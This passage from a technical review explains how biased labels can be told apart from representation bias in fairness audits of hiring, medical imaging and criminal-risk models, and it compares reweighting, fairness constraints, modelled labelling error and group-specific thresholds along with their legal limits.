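| Women, compared with men | 13% higher | +11% |
| Black, compared with white | 8% higher | +8% |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 6% lower | −5% |

The first column of figures combines all the post-trained models, and the second uses only the ten pairs.

In past experiments, human employers gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses. The models' racial bias favors Black candidates, so it can't simply have been copied from employers' past decisions.

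Post-training clearly changed the models' behaviour, but the pretrained versions are a poor baseline because their choices barely depended on qualifications. A model that chooses almost at random shows little bias even if it has learned strong associations. Post-training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, and it may have exposed existing associations as well as creating new ones.

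Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its safety examples mentioned disability less often than gender or race. Content advocating equality was 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Inside the model, post-training shifted race and gender towards hiring and disability away from it.

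This could explain why disabled candidates did worst. But with only three groups, many other differences between them could explain the pattern equally well. The most content about equality concerned race, yet women had the larger hiring advantage. The researchers did not retrain Olmo on altered data to test the explanation.

Two other studies examined Olmo's post-training stage by stage. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that during supervised fine-tuning, age bias in hiring worsened significantly and qualifications began to matter much more. Age bias hardly changed during DPO or the final reinforcement learning stage. So most of the change in this model came before the training on preference judgements, although a single model can't show whether this is typical.

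In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had Olmo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage. The pretrained model needed a different style of prompt, which could account for part of the first increase but not the later ones.

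Simple counts in the fine-tuning data did not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, a difference Gadhia and colleagues conclude was too small to explain the effect, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. This leaves the source of the shift unexplained. In the earlier study of online biographies, by contrast, the share of women in each occupation predicted much of the classifier's bias.

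Hiring bias has also changed direction between generations of models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models on over 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured applicants with white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. A 2024 model favoured those with Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. The study suggests that changes in post-training were responsible, but did not test that explanation.

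### Tracing bias in medical models

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared the demographic associations in a medical language model with those in the hospital notes it was trained on. The study filled 98 sentence templates with different combinations of race and gender. Of the statistically significant associations, 65.6% contradicted the patterns in the notes. The study concludes that the model mainly amplified bias internally instead of inheriting it from the data.

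That conclusion is too strong. ClinicalBERT's developers started from a model already trained on other text, which could have supplied associations missing from the notes. Amplification is also an odd explanation for an association opposite to the pattern in the data, since amplifying a pattern would strengthen it, not reverse it.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested four newer open models on six written cases and found no racial or sex differences after correction for multiple tests, so there was no disparity to trace to a source. One apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. The test used short, structured answers and was too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

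## How can the two causes be told apart without the true labels?

In the example with groups A and B, the reviewers passed 80% of the As marked "high" on the skills test but only 48% of the Bs. By assumption, they had overlooked qualified Bs. A company that had only its own records could explain the 48% in another way:

| | Honest labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bs marked "high" who are qualified | 48% | 80% |
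| Qualified Bs whom the reviewers miss | 0% | 40% |
| Bs marked "high" whom the reviewers pass | 48% | 48% |

If the labels are accurate, a "high" mark on the test is a good sign for As but little better than chance for Bs. The representation may then be at fault, and the company should look for a better test. If the labels are biased, the test works equally well for both groups, and the company should fix the labels.

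The two explanations produce identical records, so a statistical test on those records gives the same result whichever explanation is true. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Hinnefeld and colleagues likewise treat detecting label bias as a problem of inferring causes from observational data, with the usual difficulties.

Adding features narrows the possibilities only a little. *How to be fair?* (2024) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a person's group and true label, and proves that the recorded and true probabilities are then linearly related. If the only errors are missed positives, the relation for group B is

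$$P(Y'=1\mid x, B) = (1-m)\,P(Y=1\mid x, B),$$

where $m$ is the share of qualified Bs whom the reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers pass 60% of the most promising kind of B. Then $m$ can't be above 40%, because the true probability would exceed 1. It is exactly 40% if everyone of that kind is qualified, but the company would have to learn that from something other than the verdicts.

Counting how often researchers name each cause doesn't show which one produces more bias either. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* classified 38% of the instances of bias it found in medical studies under data representation and 19% under labels and annotation. It notes that these figures measure how often studies report each source, not how much disparity each source causes.

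### Where outside information can come from

A second measure of the outcome can expose a biased label. For example, patients' chronic conditions exposed the bias in using health costs as a label. This method assumes that the second measure doesn't have a similar bias.

If a company has trustworthy answers for some cases, it can also learn what kind of mistake its labellers make. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) does this by adapting signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people can tell positive cases from negative ones and how much evidence they need before saying yes. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in group A, but 80% and 10% in group B. Under the standard model, they judge both groups equally well but require more evidence to pass someone in group B. If the figures for group B were 76% and 39%, the reviewers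 would be applying the same standard to both groups but judging group B less well, so they would need better information about group B rather than a lower standard.

Carefully relabelling a few cases can reveal a large bias. If the reviewers miss 40% of qualified Bs, about 62% of the Bs they failed in the "high" group were qualified, whereas none were if the labels are correct. A panel of experts who reassessed ten of these people at random would almost certainly see the difference. Small biases are harder to find. If the reviewers missed only 4% of qualified Bs, the panel would have to reassess about 77 people to have a 95% chance of finding even one mistake.

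This method assumes that the panel judges correctly. It suits X-rays better than job applications, because experts can reread an X-ray but nobody can observe how well a rejected applicant would have performed.

A company can also run a counterfactual audit on its labellers by giving them matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group. This can show that group affects the verdict even if nobody knows the right verdict. The audit works only if the labellers treat these applications like real ones, and it too misses penalties on things like career breaks.

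Causal models of labelling represent assumptions as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the example, an arrow from group to verdict means that the reviewers treat the groups differently, while an arrow from group to qualification means that the groups differ in qualification. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a general diagram for decisions that people make with a model's help. It connects the true target and its recorded proxy to the decision, the model's inputs and any information that only the person deciding has.

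One arrow in their diagram runs from the decision to the outcomes. Enrolling patients in a care programme can raise their costs while improving their health, so past decisions can change how well cost reflects need. Anyone using a model of labelling that leaves out this arrow could mistake an effect of the programme for a bias in the label.

*A Causal Perspective on Label Bias* proposes a causal way to identify label bias that comes from a biased proxy. But *Fairness On The Ground* points out that causal methods are very sensitive to the structure of the causal model, which researchers usually can't verify. For example, a causal model with no arrow from group to verdict would attribute the whole difference between 80% and 48% to the applicants.

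### How much label bias would overturn a finding?

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how biased the labels would have to be to change a conclusion, even if nobody knows how biased they are. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* applies it to COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, with rearrest as the recorded label.

The main analysis assumes that police never arrest an innocent person and that they catch every Black defendant who reoffends. The researchers acknowledge that this is implausible and show how to drop the second assumption. They then vary $\alpha$, the share of all white defendants who are "hidden" reoffenders, meaning they reoffended but police did not arrest them.

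Let $p_{01}$ be the share of white defendants whom the tool rated high-risk and police did not rearrest, and $p_{00}$ the share whom it rated low-risk and police did not rearrest. The true false positive rate then lies within these limits:

$$\frac{p_{01}-\alpha}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha} \le \text{FPR}^* \le \frac{p_{01}}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha}.$$

The lower limit applies if the tool rated every hidden reoffender high-risk, and the upper limit if it rated them all low-risk. For white defendants, the recorded false positive rate was 23% and the rearrest rate was about 39%. At $\alpha=0.12$, which would make reoffending equally common among Black and white defendants, the true false positive rate could be between 4% and 29%. A similar formula gives a false negative rate between 37% and 60%, compared with the recorded 48%.

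In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. The sensitivity analysis found that if Black and white defendants really reoffended equally often, the true gaps would usually be larger than the recorded ones. This counts against the common response that the gaps merely reflect different rates of rearrest. The researchers also proved that under label bias of this kind, at least one of the two gaps is as large as it appears or larger, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

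COMPAS's defenders argued that it was well calibrated because Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. This finding was sensitive to hidden reoffenders. Under one statistical test, calibration could fail at $\alpha=0.04$ and would fail at $\alpha=0.07$ regardless of how the hidden reoffenders were distributed. Under another test, just 20 hidden reoffenders with the same score were enough to overturn the finding.

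Label bias could also make a fair tool look unfair. The researchers built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. The tool would pass a calibration test if police had failed to catch 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders in the data.

Judging whether 6.9% is realistic requires other evidence. The study cites surveys suggesting that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, though Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. A 6.9% shortfall is small by comparison, but the disparity in arrests may be much smaller for other crimes.

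The limits are wide because they allow extreme cases. At $\alpha=0.12$, COMPAS's AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, while the recorded value is about 0.69. Assuming that police miss the same share of white reoffenders at every level of risk would narrow the range, but the arrest data can't confirm that assumption. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced these limits computationally, warns that a sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can be dangerously misleading.

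### Detectors that use the recorded data

Some recent methods look for label bias without a second measure of the outcome. They work only if wrong labels leave a recognisable pattern, so it matters whether researchers tested them on real labelling errors or on errors added for the test.

Ceccon and colleagues propose a measure called separation difference, based on a classifier trained and tested on the recorded labels. It averages two comparisons:

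- how much better the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones within the advantaged group than within the disadvantaged group
- how much more often it ranks an advantaged positive above a disadvantaged negative than a disadvantaged positive above an advantaged negative

A high value of the measure is meant to indicate that the labels are biased against the disadvantaged group. The researchers validated it only on labels they had flipped themselves, at rates of up to 95%. The measure rose with the flip rate in nearly all the datasets, though barely in Compas. It stayed fairly stable when they removed people or strengthened the proxy features.

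This shows that the measure responds to added bias, but a high value in an unaltered dataset could have another cause. Ceccon and colleagues report considerable label bias by marital status in the income data, where 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people are high earners. A gap this large would make married high earners easy to distinguish from unmarried low earners even if every label were correct. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

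Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, look for individual wrong labels. An influence function estimates how the loss on test case $k$ would change if training case $j$ counted for slightly more:

$$\frac{dL_k}{d\epsilon_j} \approx -\nabla L_k^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L_j.$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss on a case, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A large positive value means the training case makes the model worse on the test case, perhaps because the training label is wrong.

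The researchers first took handwritten 4s and 9s from the MNIST collection and relabelled 20% of the training 9s as 4s. With a suitable cut-off, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. They then took chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection and removed the label for fluid around the lungs from 20% of the patients who had it. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped much more with those of right labels. In one example, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels.

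In both tests, the researchers added all the errors themselves and chose them by class, not by demographic group. The method also starts from test cases that the model gets wrong, and the researchers could identify these using test labels they hadn't corrupted. A company whose test labels were as biased as its training labels wouldn't have that information.

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) search for a few training labels that, if reversed, would change the model's prediction for one person. Finding such labels shows that the prediction depends on them, but not that they are wrong.

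*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* includes some natural differences between annotators as well as added errors. The method is to train a model on four-fifths of the images, then count the pixels in the remaining images where the model confidently disagrees with the annotator's outline. In a set of face pictures, the researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women. The suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered. For men, whose outlines they did not change, it stayed around 3%.

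Overlap with the recorded outlines, the usual measure of accuracy, was misleading. As the share of altered outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women on this measure fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

The new method's signal also weakened when the researchers altered every woman's outline, because the model learned the wrong outlines and its predictions no longer differed from them. This kind of detector works best when enough of the group's labels are correct to contrast with the wrong ones.

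The researchers also used skin images outlined by several annotators whose styles naturally differed. Before they reassigned any labels, the suspected error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. They also found a raised error rate in another skin dataset, which they left unaltered. That dataset had no verified outlines, so they couldn't tell whether one group had worse labels or was harder for the model to outline.

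### The chest X-ray dispute

The same ambiguity led to a published dispute about medical AI. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the network classified as healthy.

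In the collection with the most information about patients, the network more often called ill patients healthy if they were women, under 20, Black, Hispanic, or on Medicaid, public insurance for Americans on low incomes. It also tended to call fewer healthy patients in these groups ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, since random mistakes would have increased both kinds of error.

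Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers acknowledged that the labels might contain doctors' biases. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that this made the results hard to interpret. The training and test images were random samples of the same collections, so both sets shared any bias in the labels.

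When researchers check networks against biased labels, a network that copies the bias can look fair, as in the hiring example, and a fair network can look unfair. Suppose doctors record "no finding" for 20 of 100 ill women but recognise every ill man. A network that correctly identifies all the ill patients will appear to make 20 errors on women and none on men.

Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to using one threshold for groups with different rates of illness. In one collection, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. A network that accurately gives younger patients a higher chance of being healthy will put more of them above a single threshold for "no finding". It will miss more of the ill ones and call fewer of the healthy ones ill. Biased labels could produce the same pattern by raising a group's scores for "no finding". The pattern is therefore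 evidence against purely random error, but it doesn't show whether the cause is biased labels or the single threshold.

Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the networks were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to them and to a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022). New labels would provide better evidence than further analysis of the old ones. For example, radiologists who didn't know the patients' groups could re-read a random sample of X-rays from each group, including those marked "no finding".

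*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applies the same measure of underdiagnosis to newer models and reports a difference of about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. That difference alone doesn't show whether the labels, the features or the threshold caused it.

### Does a network that can predict race use it?

Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race can do so from several kinds of medical image, even when the images are too degraded for experts to recognise. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes this finding and suggests that a diagnostic model may base its output on race. That is possible, but the finding shows only that the images contain information about race, which a network trained to diagnose disease may not extract.

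A network's diagnosis may not depend on race even if race can be predicted from the network's internal features. Suppose the final layer computes a score $w\cdot h$ from the features $h$, and race shifts those features along a direction $u$. The shift changes the score in proportion to $w\cdot u$. If $w\cdot u$ is zero, the shift has no effect on the score, although another classifier could still use it to predict race from $h$.

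Patients' sex could be predicted almost perfectly from the chest X-rays that Ceccon and colleagues used, yet with the original labels their diagnostic network had nearly equal true positive rates for men and women. Inputs can therefore strongly encode group membership without producing a large gap in these rates, though the network may still have used sex.

Disease can also make race predictable. If one racial group is ill more often, features that represent only illness will predict race better than chance.

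To test whether a model's diagnosis uses race, researchers need to change the information about race and see whether the diagnosis changes, as Karvonen and Marks did with hiring models. As with those models, a clear effect wouldn't show where the bias began. Jones and colleagues found that biased labels can make a network encode group membership more strongly. But the groups may also differ in appearance, so researchers can detect that increase only by comparing the network with one trained on better labels.

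## Which corrections to the objective or the outputs follow?

The most direct way to correct a bad label is to replace it, as the hospital researchers did when they replaced cost with illness. Often no better label exists, but a developer can still change the training objective, the rule that turns scores into decisions, or the representation. However, the recorded data usually fit several explanations of a disparity, so each of these corrections relies on an assumption about which explanation is right.

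Extending the example with groups A and B shows what each correction does. Suppose half of the applicants in each group are marked "high" on the skills test and the rest "low". As before, 80% of those marked "high" are qualified, compared with 20% of those marked "low", so half of each group is qualified overall. Reviewers pass all the qualified As, 60% of the qualified Bs and nobody who is unqualified. The best rule is to accept everyone marked "high", but a model trained on the reviewers' verdicts accepts the As marked "high" and rejects every B.

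### Giving some examples more weight

Reweighting makes some errors count more than others during training. If errors on Bs with positive labels count more, the model will give Bs higher scores. The hard part is deciding how much more they should count.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* derives the weights from an assumption about the labellers, that they tried to be accurate but had some bias. Formally, the true labels satisfy a fairness condition such as demographic parity. The recorded labels follow the distribution closest to the truth among all those that violate the condition by a given amount. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This assumption leads to

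$$P(Y=y\mid x)\;\propto\;P(Y'=y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k\,c_k(x,y)\Big),$$

where $c_k$ expresses the fairness condition for group $k$ and the coefficient $\lambda_k$ sets the size of the correction. The paper proves that training on the recorded labels with the matching weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that the mix of applicants changes slightly.

Nobody knows the coefficients in advance, so the algorithm searches for them:

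1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
3. Raise $\lambda_k$ if group $k$'s rate is too low, and lower it if the rate is too high.
4. For each person, add up the coefficients of the groups they belong to and call the exponential of that sum $\tilde{w}$. The person's example gets weight $\tilde{w}/(1+\tilde{w})$ if its label is positive and $1/(1+\tilde{w})$ if it is negative.
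5. Retrain with the new weights and return to step 2.

Reweighting multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant within each group. In the example, the recorded odds for "high" Bs are 48 to 52, so any multiplier above 1.08 gets them accepted. The odds for "low" Bs are 12 to 88, so they stay rejected up to a multiplier of 7.3. Any multiplier between these two gives the right decisions, but none gives the right scores for both "high" and "low" Bs. A multiplier of 4.33, which raises the "high" Bs to their true 80%, also raises the "low" Bs to 37%, when only 20% of them are qualified.

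The scores are wrong because reviewers who miss a fixed share of qualified Bs don't change the odds by a constant factor. *How to be fair?* proves, for an older weighting method, that the odds do change by a constant factor when qualified Bs are missing from the data, and the same algebra applies here. Reweighting therefore corrects for underrepresentation of qualified people better than for missed positives, although its inventors presented it as a correction for label bias.

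In one test, the researchers changed 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to "2". A model trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate on the true ones. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. The researchers helped the algorithm by setting a target of 10% for the share of 2s in its predictions, which is their true share.

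The paper's other tests used five standard fairness datasets, where only the recorded labels were available. On data about crime in US communities, reweighting cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.42 to 0.01, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. If the labels were badly biased, some of those new "errors" could be corrections, but we can't tell from the data how many.

### Requiring equal true positive rates

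A developer can instead add a fairness constraint to the objective, so that training selects the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy the constraint. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that if the labels are biased, an equal-opportunity constraint can lead to the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels, although people usually expect such constraints to reduce accuracy.

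Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group.
- It is wrong about each person with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, whatever their features and group.
- Group B makes up a share $r$ of the population. Each qualified B stays in the training data with probability $\beta_+$ and each unqualified B with probability $\beta_-$.
- Labellers then mark each remaining qualified B as negative with probability $\nu$.
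- The data on group A are accurate, and there are unlimited data on both groups.

Suppose that both of these inequalities also hold:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)\beta_+-\eta\beta_-\big]>0,$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_--\eta(1-2\nu)\beta_+\big]>0.$$

Then, among classifiers with equal true positive rates on the biased data, the one with the fewest errors on those data is the best classifier for the true labels.

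If labellers miss qualified Bs at random, the developer can still measure the true positive rate for Bs. The Bs with positive labels are fewer than they should be, but they are a fair sample of all the qualified Bs, so a classifier that accepts 80% of the sample also accepts 80% of all qualified Bs. The factor $\beta_+(1-\nu)$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the true positive rate, and cancels. The measured false positive rate can be wrong, because the Bs with negative labels include the qualified people whom the labellers missed.

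The table shows the rates a company would measure on its own data for group B under different faults. The company uses the best rule, which is to accept everyone marked "high". Group A's rates are always those in the first row.

| Fault in the data on Bs | Bs accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Reviewers miss 40% of qualified Bs at random | 50% | 80% | 37% |
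| Half of the qualified Bs are missing from the data | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| Reviewers miss half of the qualified Bs marked "high" and none marked "low" | 50% | 67% | 43% |
| Reviewers miss a quarter of the qualified Bs marked "high" and all those marked "low" | 50% | 100% | 29% |

In the second row, the best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels but violates equalized odds. A company that required equalized odds would therefore rule out the best classifier because its measurements were wrong.

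With random misses and groups of the same size, accepting everyone marked "high" disagrees with 26% of the verdicts. Rejecting all the Bs disagrees with only 25%, so a model trained without the constraint does that instead. The constraint forbids this, because a company that accepts no qualified Bs would have to accept no qualified As either. Rejecting everyone disagrees with 40% of the verdicts.

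So the accurate labels of group A keep the solution from changing unless the bias is too strong. If the reviewers missed more than 75% of the qualified Bs, the constrained model would make the fewest recorded errors by rejecting everyone in both groups. Blum and Stangl show that the conditions hold for any amount of this kind of bias if Bs are at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter.

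The constraint can also succeed where reweighting fails. Suppose 6 of 24 Bs are qualified, and the features identify them perfectly. Two-thirds of the unqualified Bs are missing from the data, which leaves 6, and reviewers mark 3 of the qualified Bs as negative. The data then show 3 positives out of 12, the same 25% that the company sees in group A. Reweighting based on differences in positive rates therefore changes nothing. But because half of the qualified Bs have the wrong label, the model is equally accurate on the recorded labels whether it accepts all the qualified Bs or rejects all of them. Requiring equal true positive rates makes it accept them.

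### When the misses are not random

The theorem does not apply to the last two rows of the table. Reviewers again miss 40% of the qualified Bs, but which ones they miss depends on the test mark, so the Bs with positive labels are no longer a representative sample of the qualified Bs.

In the fourth row, the best rule appears to find only 67% of the qualified Bs. To match the rate for As by changing only its decisions on Bs, the company would also have to accept 40% of the Bs marked "low". In the fifth row, the best rule appears to find every qualified B. Matching the rate for As would then mean rejecting a fifth of the "high" Bs, which would lower the real true positive rate for Bs from 80% to 64% and add to the harm the labels had already done them. Penalties on traits such as career breaks create misses like those in the fifth row.

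The theorem also assumes no representation bias, since $\eta$ is the same for both groups. Suppose the verdicts were fair but the test identified 80% of qualified As and only 60% of qualified Bs. The best classifier would then have unequal true positive rates, so the constraint would exclude it. Satisfying the constraint would not make the test better at finding qualified Bs, because that requires better information, as Chen and colleagues argued about noise.

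Blum and Stangl's third assumption is that the classifier is equally sure about everyone, so their model has no borderline applicants. This assumption matters even if the misses are random. Liao and Naghizadeh, in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2023), studied a firm that sets cut-offs on a continuous score. When labellers miss a fixed share of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, the firm's decisions still satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity on the true labels, but the cut-offs rise for both groups and the firm's profit falls.

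Applicants with a middle mark on the skills test show why. Suppose 55% of them are qualified in each group, which is high enough that a company should accept them. The reviewers pass 55% of those in group A but only 33% of those in group B. If the groups have the same size and the same distribution of marks, the constraint makes the company treat them alike, based on the average pass rate of 44%. That rate is too low, so the company rejects everyone with a middle mark. The outcome is equal, but the company turns away qualified people from both groups.

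Even so, a constraint can be much better than none. Liao and Naghizadeh took US credit-score data, treated its repayment rates as the truth, and lowered the recorded rates for Black borrowers by up to half. Without a constraint, the most profitable rule on the biased data excluded all Black applicants, even at fairly low levels of bias. Every constraint they tried prevented this.

They also found that the right constraint depends on the direction of the error. If labellers wrongly pass unqualified people from the advantaged group at random, the recorded negatives are still a representative sample of that group's unqualified people. Equal false positive rates can then be enforced correctly using the recorded labels, but equal true positive rates generally can't. Demographic parity can be enforced correctly under both kinds of error, because it uses no labels.

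A fairness constraint that withstands label bias can still fail under representation bias. In a simulation, the researchers lowered the recorded scores of qualified people in the disadvantaged group. Models trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity no longer satisfied those constraints on the true data.

### Wrong labels or missing people?

*How to be fair?* proves that if the true labels satisfy demographic parity, a parity constraint leads towards the fair model under label bias. Blum and Stangl conclude instead that parity fails under all their kinds of bias, including pure labelling errors. *How to be fair?* is right about pure labelling errors. Changing a label doesn't change who is in the data, so the best rule still accepts 50% of each group, as the second row of the table shows.

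The third row is different because the data is missing many of the Bs that the best rule would accept. The rule therefore accepts only 40% of the Bs in the data. To reach 50%, the company would have to accept a sixth of the Bs marked "low". Among real applicants, it would then accept 58% of Bs and 50% of As.

*How to be fair?* reanalyses simulations by Wick and others, which showed the same overshoot. One model did not overshoot; its developers measured parity on a separate, representative sample of people instead of on the training data. This sample needed no labels, so the fix may be practical even if nobody can observe the true target.

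The theory did not predict all the results. In new simulations for *How to be fair?*, a method that trains a model to hide group membership from a second model did best under label bias but overcorrected when people were missing from the data. Reweighting did worse than expected even when people were missing, which is the problem it should be suited to correct. The researchers suspect that the type of classifier they used caused this.

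### Writing the labelling error into the objective

A more recent method makes the assumption about the labellers explicit. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, describe the suspected bias in a short program, which sits between the model and the recorded labels during training. For label bias, the program computes

$$P(Y'=1\mid x,a)=(1-m_a)\,h(x)+f_a\,\big(1-h(x)\big),$$

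where $h(x)$ is the model's estimate of the true probability, $m_a$ is the share of positive cases in group $a$ that labellers miss, and $f_a$ is the share of negative cases that they wrongly pass. Training compares the left-hand side with the recorded labels, and the company then uses $h(x)$. For "high" Bs in the example, $0.6\,h(x)$ has to match 0.48, so the model learns the correct 0.80. Unlike the constraints, this method doesn't require the groups to have equal outcomes.

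The researchers tested the new method on data about 856 students whose exam results were known. Earlier researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students, and the annotators had then predicted from the students' records who would pass. The models trained on these predictions. When scored against the real exam results, the new method had a higher F1 score than the other corrections tested, including one that adjusts a finished model's outputs to reach parity. The other corrections looked better when scored against the annotators' labels, so a developer with only those labels would have picked the wrong method.

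The new method still did worse than a model trained on the real results, even though the researchers assumed that the annotators' error rates were known. In simulations, small mistakes in these rates did little harm. But the method can't reliably learn the error rates and the classifier together, because several combinations fit the recorded labels equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from a small sample that has both the recorded labels and the real results.

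### Moving the cut-off

Developers can also change how people use a model's scores without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing a separate threshold for each group so that the true positive rates match. Matching the false positive rates too can require making some decisions at random.

If the company knows that reviewers miss a share $m$ of qualified Bs at random, it can calculate the right threshold for Bs. Each B's score is $1-m$ times the true probability, so a threshold of 0.5 for As corresponds to $0.5\times 0.6=0.30$ for Bs. The company would then accept Bs with a high mark (0.48) or a middle mark (0.33) and reject those with a low mark (0.12). These decisions are all right, including those on the borderline applicants whom the constrained model rejected.

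According to *How to be fair?*, any correction for random labelling errors or randomly missing people is equivalent to choosing thresholds like these, because it never changes the order of people within a group. The data do not determine which thresholds to choose. In one of the paper's invented datasets, 56% of men and 44% of women have positive labels. Even if we assume the true rates are equal and only the labels are wrong, the shared rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

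Changing the threshold cannot fix a label that ranks people wrongly within a group. If a hospital lowered the enrolment threshold for Black patients but kept predicting cost, it would enrol more Black patients, but would choose those with the largest expected bills rather than those with the greatest need. Changing the threshold also cannot make up for poor features, because it only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing another.

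Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make the best-known case for acting on the outputs, in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that someone who cares about equity should still build the most accurate predictor, using race as an input if that helps, and then set a different threshold for each racial group. Their reason is that however many Black students a college wants to admit, it should choose those with the highest predicted performance, and a more accurate predictor makes that choice better. In their data on US college students, adding race to the predictor allowed a college to admit more Black students while also raising the predicted grades of the admitted class.

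This argument holds only if the label is unbiased. If the label is biased, the predictor that most accurately matches it is the one that best reproduces the bias, and adding group membership can help it do so. In the A and B example, the model rejects the "high" Bs only if it can tell them from the As. A lower threshold can undo this if the bias affects all qualified Bs equally. If the bias depends on their features, the ranking is wrong too, and the college or company would choose the wrong people from each group.

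### What the law allows

Employers in the United States have little freedom to use group-specific thresholds. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them to adjust scores, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring tool with one threshold for men and another for women would break this rule if the tool counts as such a test. Universities would also find it hard to defend a lower threshold for Black applicants, because the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023.

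US law also recognises disparate impact, harm to a group from a rule that looks neutral. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order could not repeal the statutes behind these cases, and it did not relax the ban on separate cut-offs.

It is less clear how these rules apply to training. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* suggests that courts might treat changed labels as falsified data, and presents weighting the training examples as safer because it leaves the labels unchanged. This legal opinion comes from two computer scientists, and a court might also object to the weights because they depend on people's group.

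The European Union's AI Act regulates the data more than the decision rule. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Providers must document how they labelled their data and what they assume the data measure, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps against those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

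These duties cover both biased labels and underrepresentation, but Article 10 doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or correction method. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

### Removing group from the representation

If a representation $R$ is statistically independent of group $A$, every decision rule $d$ that uses only $R$ satisfies demographic parity:

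$$P(d(R)=1\mid A=a)=P(d(R)=1)\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

This holds whatever labels the model learned from, so biased labels can no longer produce a gap in acceptance rates. In the earlier product formula, the factor for group encoding becomes zero. However, real differences disappear as well, which is why Islev and colleagues rejected this approach for admissions. An independent representation therefore builds in the assumption that the groups should have equal outcomes, just as a parity constraint does.

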